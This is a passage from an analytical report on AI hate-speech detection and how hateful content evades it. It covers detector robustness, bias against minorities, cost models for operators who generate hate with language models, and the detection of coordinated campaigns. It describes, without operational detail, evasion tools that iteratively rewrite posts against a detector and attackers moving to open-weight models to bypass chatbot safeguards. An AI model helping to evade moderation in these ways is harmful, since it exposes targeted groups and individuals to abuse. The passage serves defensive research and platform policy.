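On ToxiGen, where half the texts are hateful, retraining on altered examples worked better than switching off two attention heads. It raised accuracy on altered texts to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, compared with 29% and 30%, and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. On Jigsaw, the same retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6 and 11 points. An operator can't assume that a defence that works on one kind of text will work on another.

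### Test scores age

If language and evasion tactics keep changing, a detector's published score describes its performance on texts from a particular time. Vidgen and colleagues report that the best F1 on the same well-known collection of tweets rose from 0.74 in 2016 to 0.93 in 2018, yet detectors still made serious errors elsewhere. *HALTT* (2026) cites several studies in which detectors did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

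Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared how 20 models ranked on four fixed tests and on the dated Reddit posts. Models that did well on one fixed test tended to do well on the others, but not on the dated posts. The correlations with the dated posts were slightly negative, from −0.15 to −0.28. With so few models, these values are compatible with no relationship, so the safest conclusion is that a high score on a fixed test was little help in choosing a detector for the Reddit posts.

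The study's year-by-year results are weaker evidence of ageing. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. But the hateful share of posts also fell, which lowers F1 on its own. Judging by the scores of a small model that never flagged anything, that share went from about 50% to 29%. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64 on the 2022 posts, so most of the decline was probably not caused by changes in language.

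A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word or usage that kept the meaning. A good detector should classify both versions the same way. GPT-4o classified them differently in 9% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. The rate was 3.5% for the first detector from *Learning from the Worst* and 6.5% for the last.

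### Stricter detection and who bears its errors

An operator who can't retrain quickly enough can respond to evasion by flagging posts on weaker evidence, but this tends to flag more harmless posts too. Zhang and colleagues tested six judges on 14,385 human-written posts and varied how many had to vote "hateful" before a post counted as hate. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

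| Votes needed | Hateful posts flagged | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 31% | 4% |
| 5 of 6 | 79% | 13% |
| 4 of 6 | 92% | 24% |
| 3 of 6 | 96% | 35% |

Going from five votes to three catches 17 more of every 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags another 21 of every 100 acceptable ones. Because hate is rare on most platforms, the change would remove far more harmless posts than hateful ones. The exact rates would differ for everyday conversation, but the trade-off would remain.

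The additional mistakes affect some groups more than others. If a detector has learned to associate the word "gay" or "Muslim" with hate, a stricter setting will first catch borderline posts that contain those words, many of them written by gay or Muslim people. The same happens to speakers of a dialect in which words that outsiders use as insults are casual or friendly. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite research, including a 2019 study led by Maarten Sap, on the risk that moderation errors disproportionately affect minorities. They add that a chatbot's safety filter can inherit the problem and block most text that merely mentions a minority.

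Detectors also miss more hate against some groups than others, partly because training data covers some groups much better. Zhang and colleagues found that the three most frequent targets in one widely used collection accounted for 44% of its labelled examples, and the ten least frequent for under 3%. Repairs can also help some groups more than others. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads, accuracy on altered ToxiGen texts rose by more than 40 points for texts about Native Americans, but by as little as 10 points for texts about Chinese people. A stricter detector can therefore remove more of some groups' own posts and still protect those groups less.

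Retraining a detector on balanced data, as in ToxiGen and PersonaHate, addresses the cause of its errors better than changing its threshold does. Until a detector improves, Shen and colleagues suggest assigning more human moderators to posts about the groups on which it performs worst.

### The cost of openness

Users need to know a platform's rules to follow them, and they need to know why a post was removed to appeal the decision. Researchers need access to detectors and test data to find errors like those above. All of this also helps people trying to evade moderation. In their experiment, Jian and colleagues passed the moderating model's explanations directly to the program rewriting the posts. They did not repeat the test without the explanations, so it is unclear how much these helped.

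Researchers have handled the risk of misuse in different ways. Hartvigsen and colleagues published their data and code, including the part designed to produce text that detectors misjudge, and argued that ignoring the risk would not remove it. Vidgen and colleagues also published everything. They accepted that someone could study their detectors to learn how to evade them, but thought this unlikely to matter because they had revealed no new weaknesses. Shen and colleagues, whose work includes attacks on real services, review each request for their data and code, and informed OpenAI and Google before publication. Jian and colleagues plan a controlled release and will withhold the original posts.

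The more cautious approach makes sense for working attack tools, which help an evader directly. It is harder to justify for detectors and test sets, because defenders have gained much from open ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used ToxiGen to look for weak components, and Zhang and colleagues improved the LFTW detector with new data. Vidgen and colleagues had let anyone download the detector's later versions, and without that access Di Bonaventura and colleagues could not have shown that those versions were no better on ordinary posts.

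Platforms can also explain removals while limiting how much evaders learn about the detector. Someone appealing a removal needs to know which rule the post broke and which passage broke it, but doesn't need the detector's exact score or hundreds of chances to see how the score changes. Limiting repeated, nearly identical submissions would take away much of the access on which the 96% result depended. Platforms can't limit submissions to a detector that people have already downloaded.

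## Does the advantage lie with those who generate hate?

Hiding a detector's scores and limiting repeated submissions make evasion slower. Some people think that those who generate hate will stay ahead regardless, for five reasons:

1. Generating a hateful post costs almost nothing.
2. Someone who posts hate needs only one success among many attempts.
3. Moderators also have to spare acceptable speech.
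4. Law, policy and appeals bind moderators but not the people they moderate.
5. Someone who generates hate can choose the weakest model, language or platform.

The question of whether attacking or defending is easier comes from military strategy. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) apply it to AI in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than defending everything. But they add that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so the answer for hacking or disinformation may not hold for hate speech.

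### The cost of writing

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compared the cost of hiring people to write propaganda with the cost of using a model. Job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across those ranges, the average cost was $0.44 a post. At 2023 prices, hosted models cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 for a post of about 40 tokens, so a hired writer cost roughly 180 times as much per post as the more expensive model.

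Musser expected most operators to have a person check each post before it went out. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a worker writes in an hour, and α is how many times faster checking is than writing. IC is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of its posts that are usable. In the middle of Musser's ranges, the wage is $5.47, a worker writes 15 posts an hour, checking is six times as fast, and the model costs about a cent a post. Writing by hand then costs 36 cents a post. If three-quarters of the model's posts are usable, a usable post from the model costs 9 cents, including checking.

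Using a language model was estimated to save money once about 25% of its posts were usable, and a highly reliable model to cut the cost of content by up to 70%. These are rough figures based on a handful of reports about one country's propagandists, and the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 51%.

Hate is probably easier to automate than propaganda, because crude abuse doesn't have to be consistent or persuasive. This kind of post costs almost nothing to write. Musser accepts that full automation could work when the quality of individual posts doesn't matter, and Kilcher's bots posted on 4chan without anyone approving each message.

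### The cost of a post that stays up

Every post also needs an account, and platforms remove some posts and ban some accounts. The average cost of each post that survives is

(c + a/k) / (1 − r)

where c is the cost of writing one post, a is the cost of an account, k is the number of posts an account makes before the platform bans it, and r is the share of posts removed. Dividing by 1 − r charges the removed posts to the surviving ones. If a platform removes 90% of the posts, for example, an operator has to make ten for each one that stays up.

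Fake accounts are cheap. Registering one usually requires a phone number that can receive a verification code, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards supply these codes in bulk. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, and 11 for TikTok. These figures come from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, although the index itself gives a typical price of around 50 cents per verification, with wide variation by service and country.

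The table applies the formula to these prices. The removal rates and the numbers of posts per account are invented. The writing costs come from Musser and are based on the higher 2023 price for the model.

| Set-up | c | a | k | r | Cost per surviving post | Accounts' share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, unattended | $0.0024 | $0.10 | 10 | 90% | $0.12 | 81% |
| Same, weak moderation | $0.0024 | $0.10 | 100 | 50% | $0.007 | 29% |
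| Same as first row, dearer accounts | $0.0024 | $0.50 | 10 | 90% | $0.52 | 95% |
| Same as first row, better detector | $0.0024 | $0.10 | 10 | 99% | $1.24 | 81% |
| Model, a person checks each post | $0.094 | $0.10 | 10 | 90% | $1.04 | 10% |
| Hired writer | $0.44 | $0.10 | 10 | 90% | $4.50 | 2% |

Replacing a hired writer with an unattended model cuts the cost by 97%. The account is then the main expense unless it lasts for more than about 42 posts. Making the model free would only lower the cost in the first row from 12 cents to 10, so further falls in the price of text would make little difference.

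The account's true share is probably larger, because the verification code is only part of its cost. Paying a worker for ten minutes to set up a profile would add 91 cents at Musser's middle wage. Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content.

One market price suggests that the estimates are roughly right. The index cites a NATO-affiliated study from 2022–2023 in which €10 bought 200 comments, or 5 cents each. That is far below Musser's 44 cents for a hired writer, perhaps because sellers reuse text. Models would therefore save less money for someone content with repetitive comments, though they would still add variety.

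Detection raises the cost of keeping a hateful post online in two ways, because the poster has to replace both removed posts and banned accounts. Suppose a platform bans an account after three removals. If it removes 90% of hateful posts, an account lasts for 3.3 posts on average, so getting one post to stay online takes ten posts and three accounts, which cost about 32 cents in total. If the platform removes only half the posts, the cost falls to less than 4 cents.

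Moderation can multiply the cost many times over and still leave it low. A thousand surviving posts cost $124, or about 12 cents each. None of these sums would deter a government, or even a hostile person with a modest budget.

### Ten times as much hate

If posts are this cheap to generate, their number could rise a great deal. In the earlier example of a million posts, a detector with 90% recall missed 1,000 of the 10,000 hateful ones. If the number of hateful posts rises tenfold to 100,000 and recall stays the same, the detector misses 10,000. Recall would have to rise to 99% to keep the number of missed posts at 1,000.

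Lowering the threshold raises recall but also flags more acceptable posts. Even the loosest setting of PersonaHate's six judges fell short of 99% recall, and at its false positive rate the platform in the example would flag nearly 350,000 acceptable posts.

Ten times as much hate speech would give reviewers about 2.4 times as many posts to check, if the detector still flags 5% of acceptable posts. The number of acceptable posts hasn't changed, so the number of false positives would stay the same. Total flags would rise from 58,500 to 139,500, and the detector's precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually hate speech, would rise from 15% to 65%.

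The calculation also assumes that each post must be detected separately. If one operator is behind the 90,000 additional posts, a platform that finds the operator's accounts can remove all of the posts, including those its detector missed. The argument for 99% recall is therefore strongest when the additional posts come from many unconnected people.

### When one success is enough

If a platform removed each hateful post independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n posts stayed up would be 1 − rⁿ. With 90% removal, someone would need 22 posts for a 90% chance that at least one would stay up. With 99% removal they would need 230, which a model can write for less than a dollar.

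Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that recognises one version of an insult tends to recognise others. An account also may not last long enough to make 230 attempts. Evasion tools can find versions that get past the detector, but the most successful tools in the experiments needed far more feedback than most platforms give.

A larger problem is that the comparison with computer security is weak. An intruder who finds one hole may gain access to a whole network, whereas a hateful post that gets past moderation gives its author no control over anything else. One such post may be enough to hurt a particular person who reads it, but it does little for someone who wants a whole forum to seem hostile to a minority.

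### Rules that bind only moderators

An operator loses a fraction of a cent on a failed post and perhaps ten cents on a banned account. When a moderator makes a mistake, an innocent person loses a post or an account, and such mistakes often fall disproportionately on members of the groups that hate speech targets. Better technology can reduce this difference but not remove it. A platform could always catch more hate if it accepted more wrongful removals and bans.

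Legal duties have a more mixed effect. Appeals take staff time, but users normally appeal after a removal, so the post is already offline while the platform reconsiders. Appeals also reveal errors that the platform can use to improve its detector.

Law can also make hate more expensive to post. The University of Cambridge reports that verifying a fake account for use in the United States or Britain is almost as cheap as in Russia, while prices are high in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. In the formula, such rules raise *a*. They also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, including some targets of hate. An operator may be able to get around the rules by using a number from a cheaper country.

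### Choosing the weakest point

Musser's analysis supports the claim about models. If propagandists could use only a hosted model, its developer could remove the incentive to use it by detecting about 4% of their requests and banning the accounts. Propagandists would then lose so much time opening new accounts that hiring writers would be cheaper. A downloadable model changes this, because propagandists can switch to it if the bans become too costly. When the downloadable model performed 90% as well as the hosted one, monitoring added less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, while using a model instead of hiring writers saved about $3 million.

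The direction of this result is more reliable than the dollar amount. Elsewhere Musser gives $740,000 for an even closer substitute, although a closer substitute should make monitoring matter less, not more. But open-weight models have improved since 2023, so switching to them has probably become more attractive.

Choosing a platform involves a trade-off that choosing a model doesn't. An unmoderated site will carry any amount of hate, but the intended readers may not be there. To reach a Muslim politician's followers, for instance, an operator has to post on a platform they use and deal with its detectors.

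Operators have the least freedom in choosing a language, because their readers have to understand the post. They can't reach an English-speaking audience by writing in Amharic. But GPT-4o failed to flag most of the hateful Amharic comments in the Ethiopian study, which suggests that someone who wants to attack Amharic speakers already benefits from weak moderation in that language. The advantage therefore varies between communities, and a global average would hide it from the people most exposed to it.

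### Readers are scarcer than text

All of this concerns the supply of hateful posts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) that supply was never the main obstacle to spreading disinformation, because getting it into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and generative AI does not reduce that cost.

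Their main example is a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and a hoaxer could have made a better one in Photoshop. It spread because a blue check made the account that posted it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

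Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that more misinformation will spread further only if people want more than they can find, or if there is currently too little of it. They see no evidence of either. Many false stories already go unnoticed, most people see few of them, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. AI can't increase the time people spend reading, however many posts it produces. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), after AI did not have the outsized effects that many had predicted for the 2024 elections.

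This objection is strong against predictions that machine-written hate will flood everyone's feed. It fits OpenAI's finding that most comments from the accounts it banned for covert influence campaigns attracted hardly any readers. It also exposes a gap in the cost formula, which counts a post as a success if it stays up, even if nobody sees it.

The objection is weaker for hate speech than for misinformation, though, because a hateful message can harm a reader who never wanted it, while a false story needs a reader willing to believe it. Anyone who can reply to a person's post can reach that person without a large following or a recommendation from the platform. Anonymous forums are vulnerable too, since Kilcher didn't need an influential account to be visible on 4chan.

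Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with strong media. Generative AI might do more damage elsewhere, perhaps in the same places where detectors work badly in the local language.

### Accounts, timing and networks

Rewording a post with a language model doesn't remove every trace of how the post reached the platform. Someone still has to register the accounts, log in from somewhere and publish at particular times. To have any combined effect, the accounts also have to pursue the same subject or target. On 4chan, the rate of posting exposed Kilcher's first bot more than the wording of its messages did.

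*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) gives evidence that such traces are common. Astroturfing means using fake accounts to imitate a spontaneous popular movement. The researchers studied campaigns on several continents and found very similar patterns in all of them, which they attribute to the workers' lack of motivation. People paid to pose as enthusiasts put little effort into giving each account its own personality or varying its behaviour, and their employers have limited means of making them try harder.

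Language models weaken that explanation. A program can do the tedious work of giving a thousand accounts different voices, so operators no longer need to rely on copied text, which Musser describes as an important clue to coordinated activity. The accounts still need to promote a common message.

*TeleTwin* (2026) describes a way to test whether detectors can pick out campaigns that use language models. The researchers added artificial campaign channels to data from up to 195 ordinary Telegram channels that were active at the same time. They also placed the campaign in a simulation of Telegram, where each campaign channel imitated the voice and activity rate of a real one and posted ordinary messages as cover. There they could also count how often ordinary channels forwarded the campaign's posts or restated its message in their own. Such restatements are hard for any detector that looks for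 a common message to handle, because the accounts posting them may have no connection to the campaign.

The researchers also checked for political bias. They set each detector to find 80% of the campaign channels, then compared how often it wrongly flagged ordinary channels with different political perspectives. Such bias matters for hate speech too, because people who organise against racism also post similar messages at similar times, and a detector of coordination could easily mistake them for a hate campaign.

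Weak clues about single posts can become much stronger when combined. Suppose an AI-text detector flags 90% of machine-written posts and 5% of human ones, and machines write 10% of ordinary posts. The detector will flag 13.5% of ordinary posts, so a single flag is weak evidence. Now suppose 20 new accounts post about the same person within an hour. If a model wrote all the posts, the detector should flag about 18. If they were ordinary posts and the detector's errors were independent, the chance of ten or more flags would be about 1 in 10,000.

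*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) uses a similar principle. Grimme had GPT write messages, inserted them into real streams of social media posts, and tested several detectors on individual messages. RoBERTa, a fairly small language model trained as a classifier, performed best. Grimme then combined its results by user, period and topic, which revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In real posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the method found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

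The results from the planted campaigns are more convincing than those from the election, because Grimme knew which planted messages were artificial. Nobody has a complete list of the machine-written election posts, so some of the apparent increase could come from the detector's mistakes. The study is also about disinformation, so although its method would find groups of suspicious posts, a separate detector would still have to judge whether they were hateful. If the message-level detector fails on very short text or text from retrained models, combining its results will not help much.

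Even so, this objection seriously weakens the idea that unlimited rewording guarantees an advantage. *When Detection Fails* recommends combining the text with information about accounts and the connections between them. A platform can do this much better than an outside researcher because it can see logins, phone numbers and deleted accounts. An operator can avoid some of these checks by posting slowly from a few accounts, but then loses much of the volume that made the model attractive.

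### Better models for both sides

Advances in language models help platforms recognise hate speech as well as helping people write it. In an extract from the book *Governing Babel*, Wihbey (2025) describes generative AI as the first technology that might have both the scale and the flexible understanding of language needed to moderate global platforms. Wihbey adds that it is still flawed, but that some experienced people in the industry see real promise in it.

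Moderators probably have more to gain from better language models than people who generate hate do. A model from 2021 could already write posts that passed on 4chan, and a more capable one has little room to make a two-sentence insult more hurtful. Detectors still struggle with sarcasm, quotation and less common languages, and a more capable model could help with all three.

But moderators have to run their model on everyone's posts, while an operator runs one only for their own. In the earlier example of a million posts, suppose 10,000 are hateful and 40 tokens each. If a platform processes every post along with the 767-token antisemitism policy that Patel and colleagues used, it handles about 2,000 times as many tokens as the hateful posts contain. Processing the policy once and storing the result could reduce the ratio to around 100. A lightweight classifier that clears most posts first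 would reduce the computation further, but the language model would never process any hateful posts that the classifier missed.

Evasion can also improve, because a more capable model without refusal training could find disguises that today's models can't. Which side gains more will probably depend on whether the hate is crude or carefully disguised.

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five six-hour workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with a total of 43 trust and safety experts from companies, universities and civil society. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. The participants discussed their experience of generative AI, the changes they expected within two years, and how attackers might use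 it.

Participants in every field thought that AI let attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and that people with little skill or money could now do things that once required an organisation. One expert on hate and harassment called AI "so much cheaper than renting a troll farm" and said attackers could also use it to target people more personally. Others described attackers moving to open-weight models after commercial chatbots added safeguards, and sharing what they learned with less capable groups.

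The participants hoped AI would help defenders by finding harmful content at scale, assisting with investigations, writing persuasive replies to propaganda, supporting users and sparing moderators some of the worst material. They expected attacks to outpace existing defences at first and stronger defences to follow.

The list of attackers' gains has stronger support, because participants had already seen many of them, while the defenders' gains were mostly hopes. The workshops also encouraged such hopes by ending with an exercise in which participants wrote optimistic stories about AI reducing harm two years later. Each field had only one group of eight to ten people, the meetings took place at Google offices, and four of the five researchers worked for Google. The discussions ran from March 2024 to January 2025, so they predate many of the models that platforms could use now.

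The participants' comments on resources may be the most useful for judging whether any advantage will last. A child safety expert described workloads that sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while budgets stagnated. The expert on hate and harassment complained that companies spent heavily on future AI while neglecting present problems. If they are right, part of the attackers' advantage comes from how much companies choose to spend on moderation rather than from language models themselves, and that part need not be permanent.

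### Attacking one person

A language model's low price is almost irrelevant to the harassment of one person. Frightening a neighbour may take only three messages, which a hired writer would produce for $1.32 at Musser's rate and most harassers would write themselves for nothing. Mass posting that aims to change what thousands of people see also requires accounts, readers and time, and each gives a platform a chance to intervene.

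A model can still make such an attack worse. It can mention a person's job, family or recent loss in every message, write fluently in a language the harasser barely speaks, and continue after a human would have tired. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' workshops also worried that more people could become targets. They talked mainly about altered pictures of teachers and students, which used to take time and some skill with Photoshop to make. Models make less difference to who can write abusive text, since anyone can write an insult.

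The scarcity of attention does little to protect a person who is targeted directly. Kapoor and Narayanan make exceptions to their argument for voice-cloning scams and for sexual images made without consent, which cause great distress even if few people see them. Personal harassment belongs with these cases, because the person it is meant to hurt is already reading it.

Detection also helps less when messages are aimed at one person. If someone sends 20 messages and a platform has an independent 90% chance of blocking each one, there is an 88% chance that at least one arrives. If the platform has a 99% chance of blocking each one, the chance is still 18%. Removing a message is too late once the target has read it. And a few messages from one account don't form the patterns that reveal a campaign.

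A harasser who uses many accounts can be conspicuous whatever the messages say, as when a hundred new profiles reply to one person within an hour. A platform can hold back their messages before deciding whether each one is hateful, and the target can choose to receive replies only from people they already follow. Restricting replies this way makes extra accounts much less useful to the harasser, but it also blocks friendly or useful replies from strangers.
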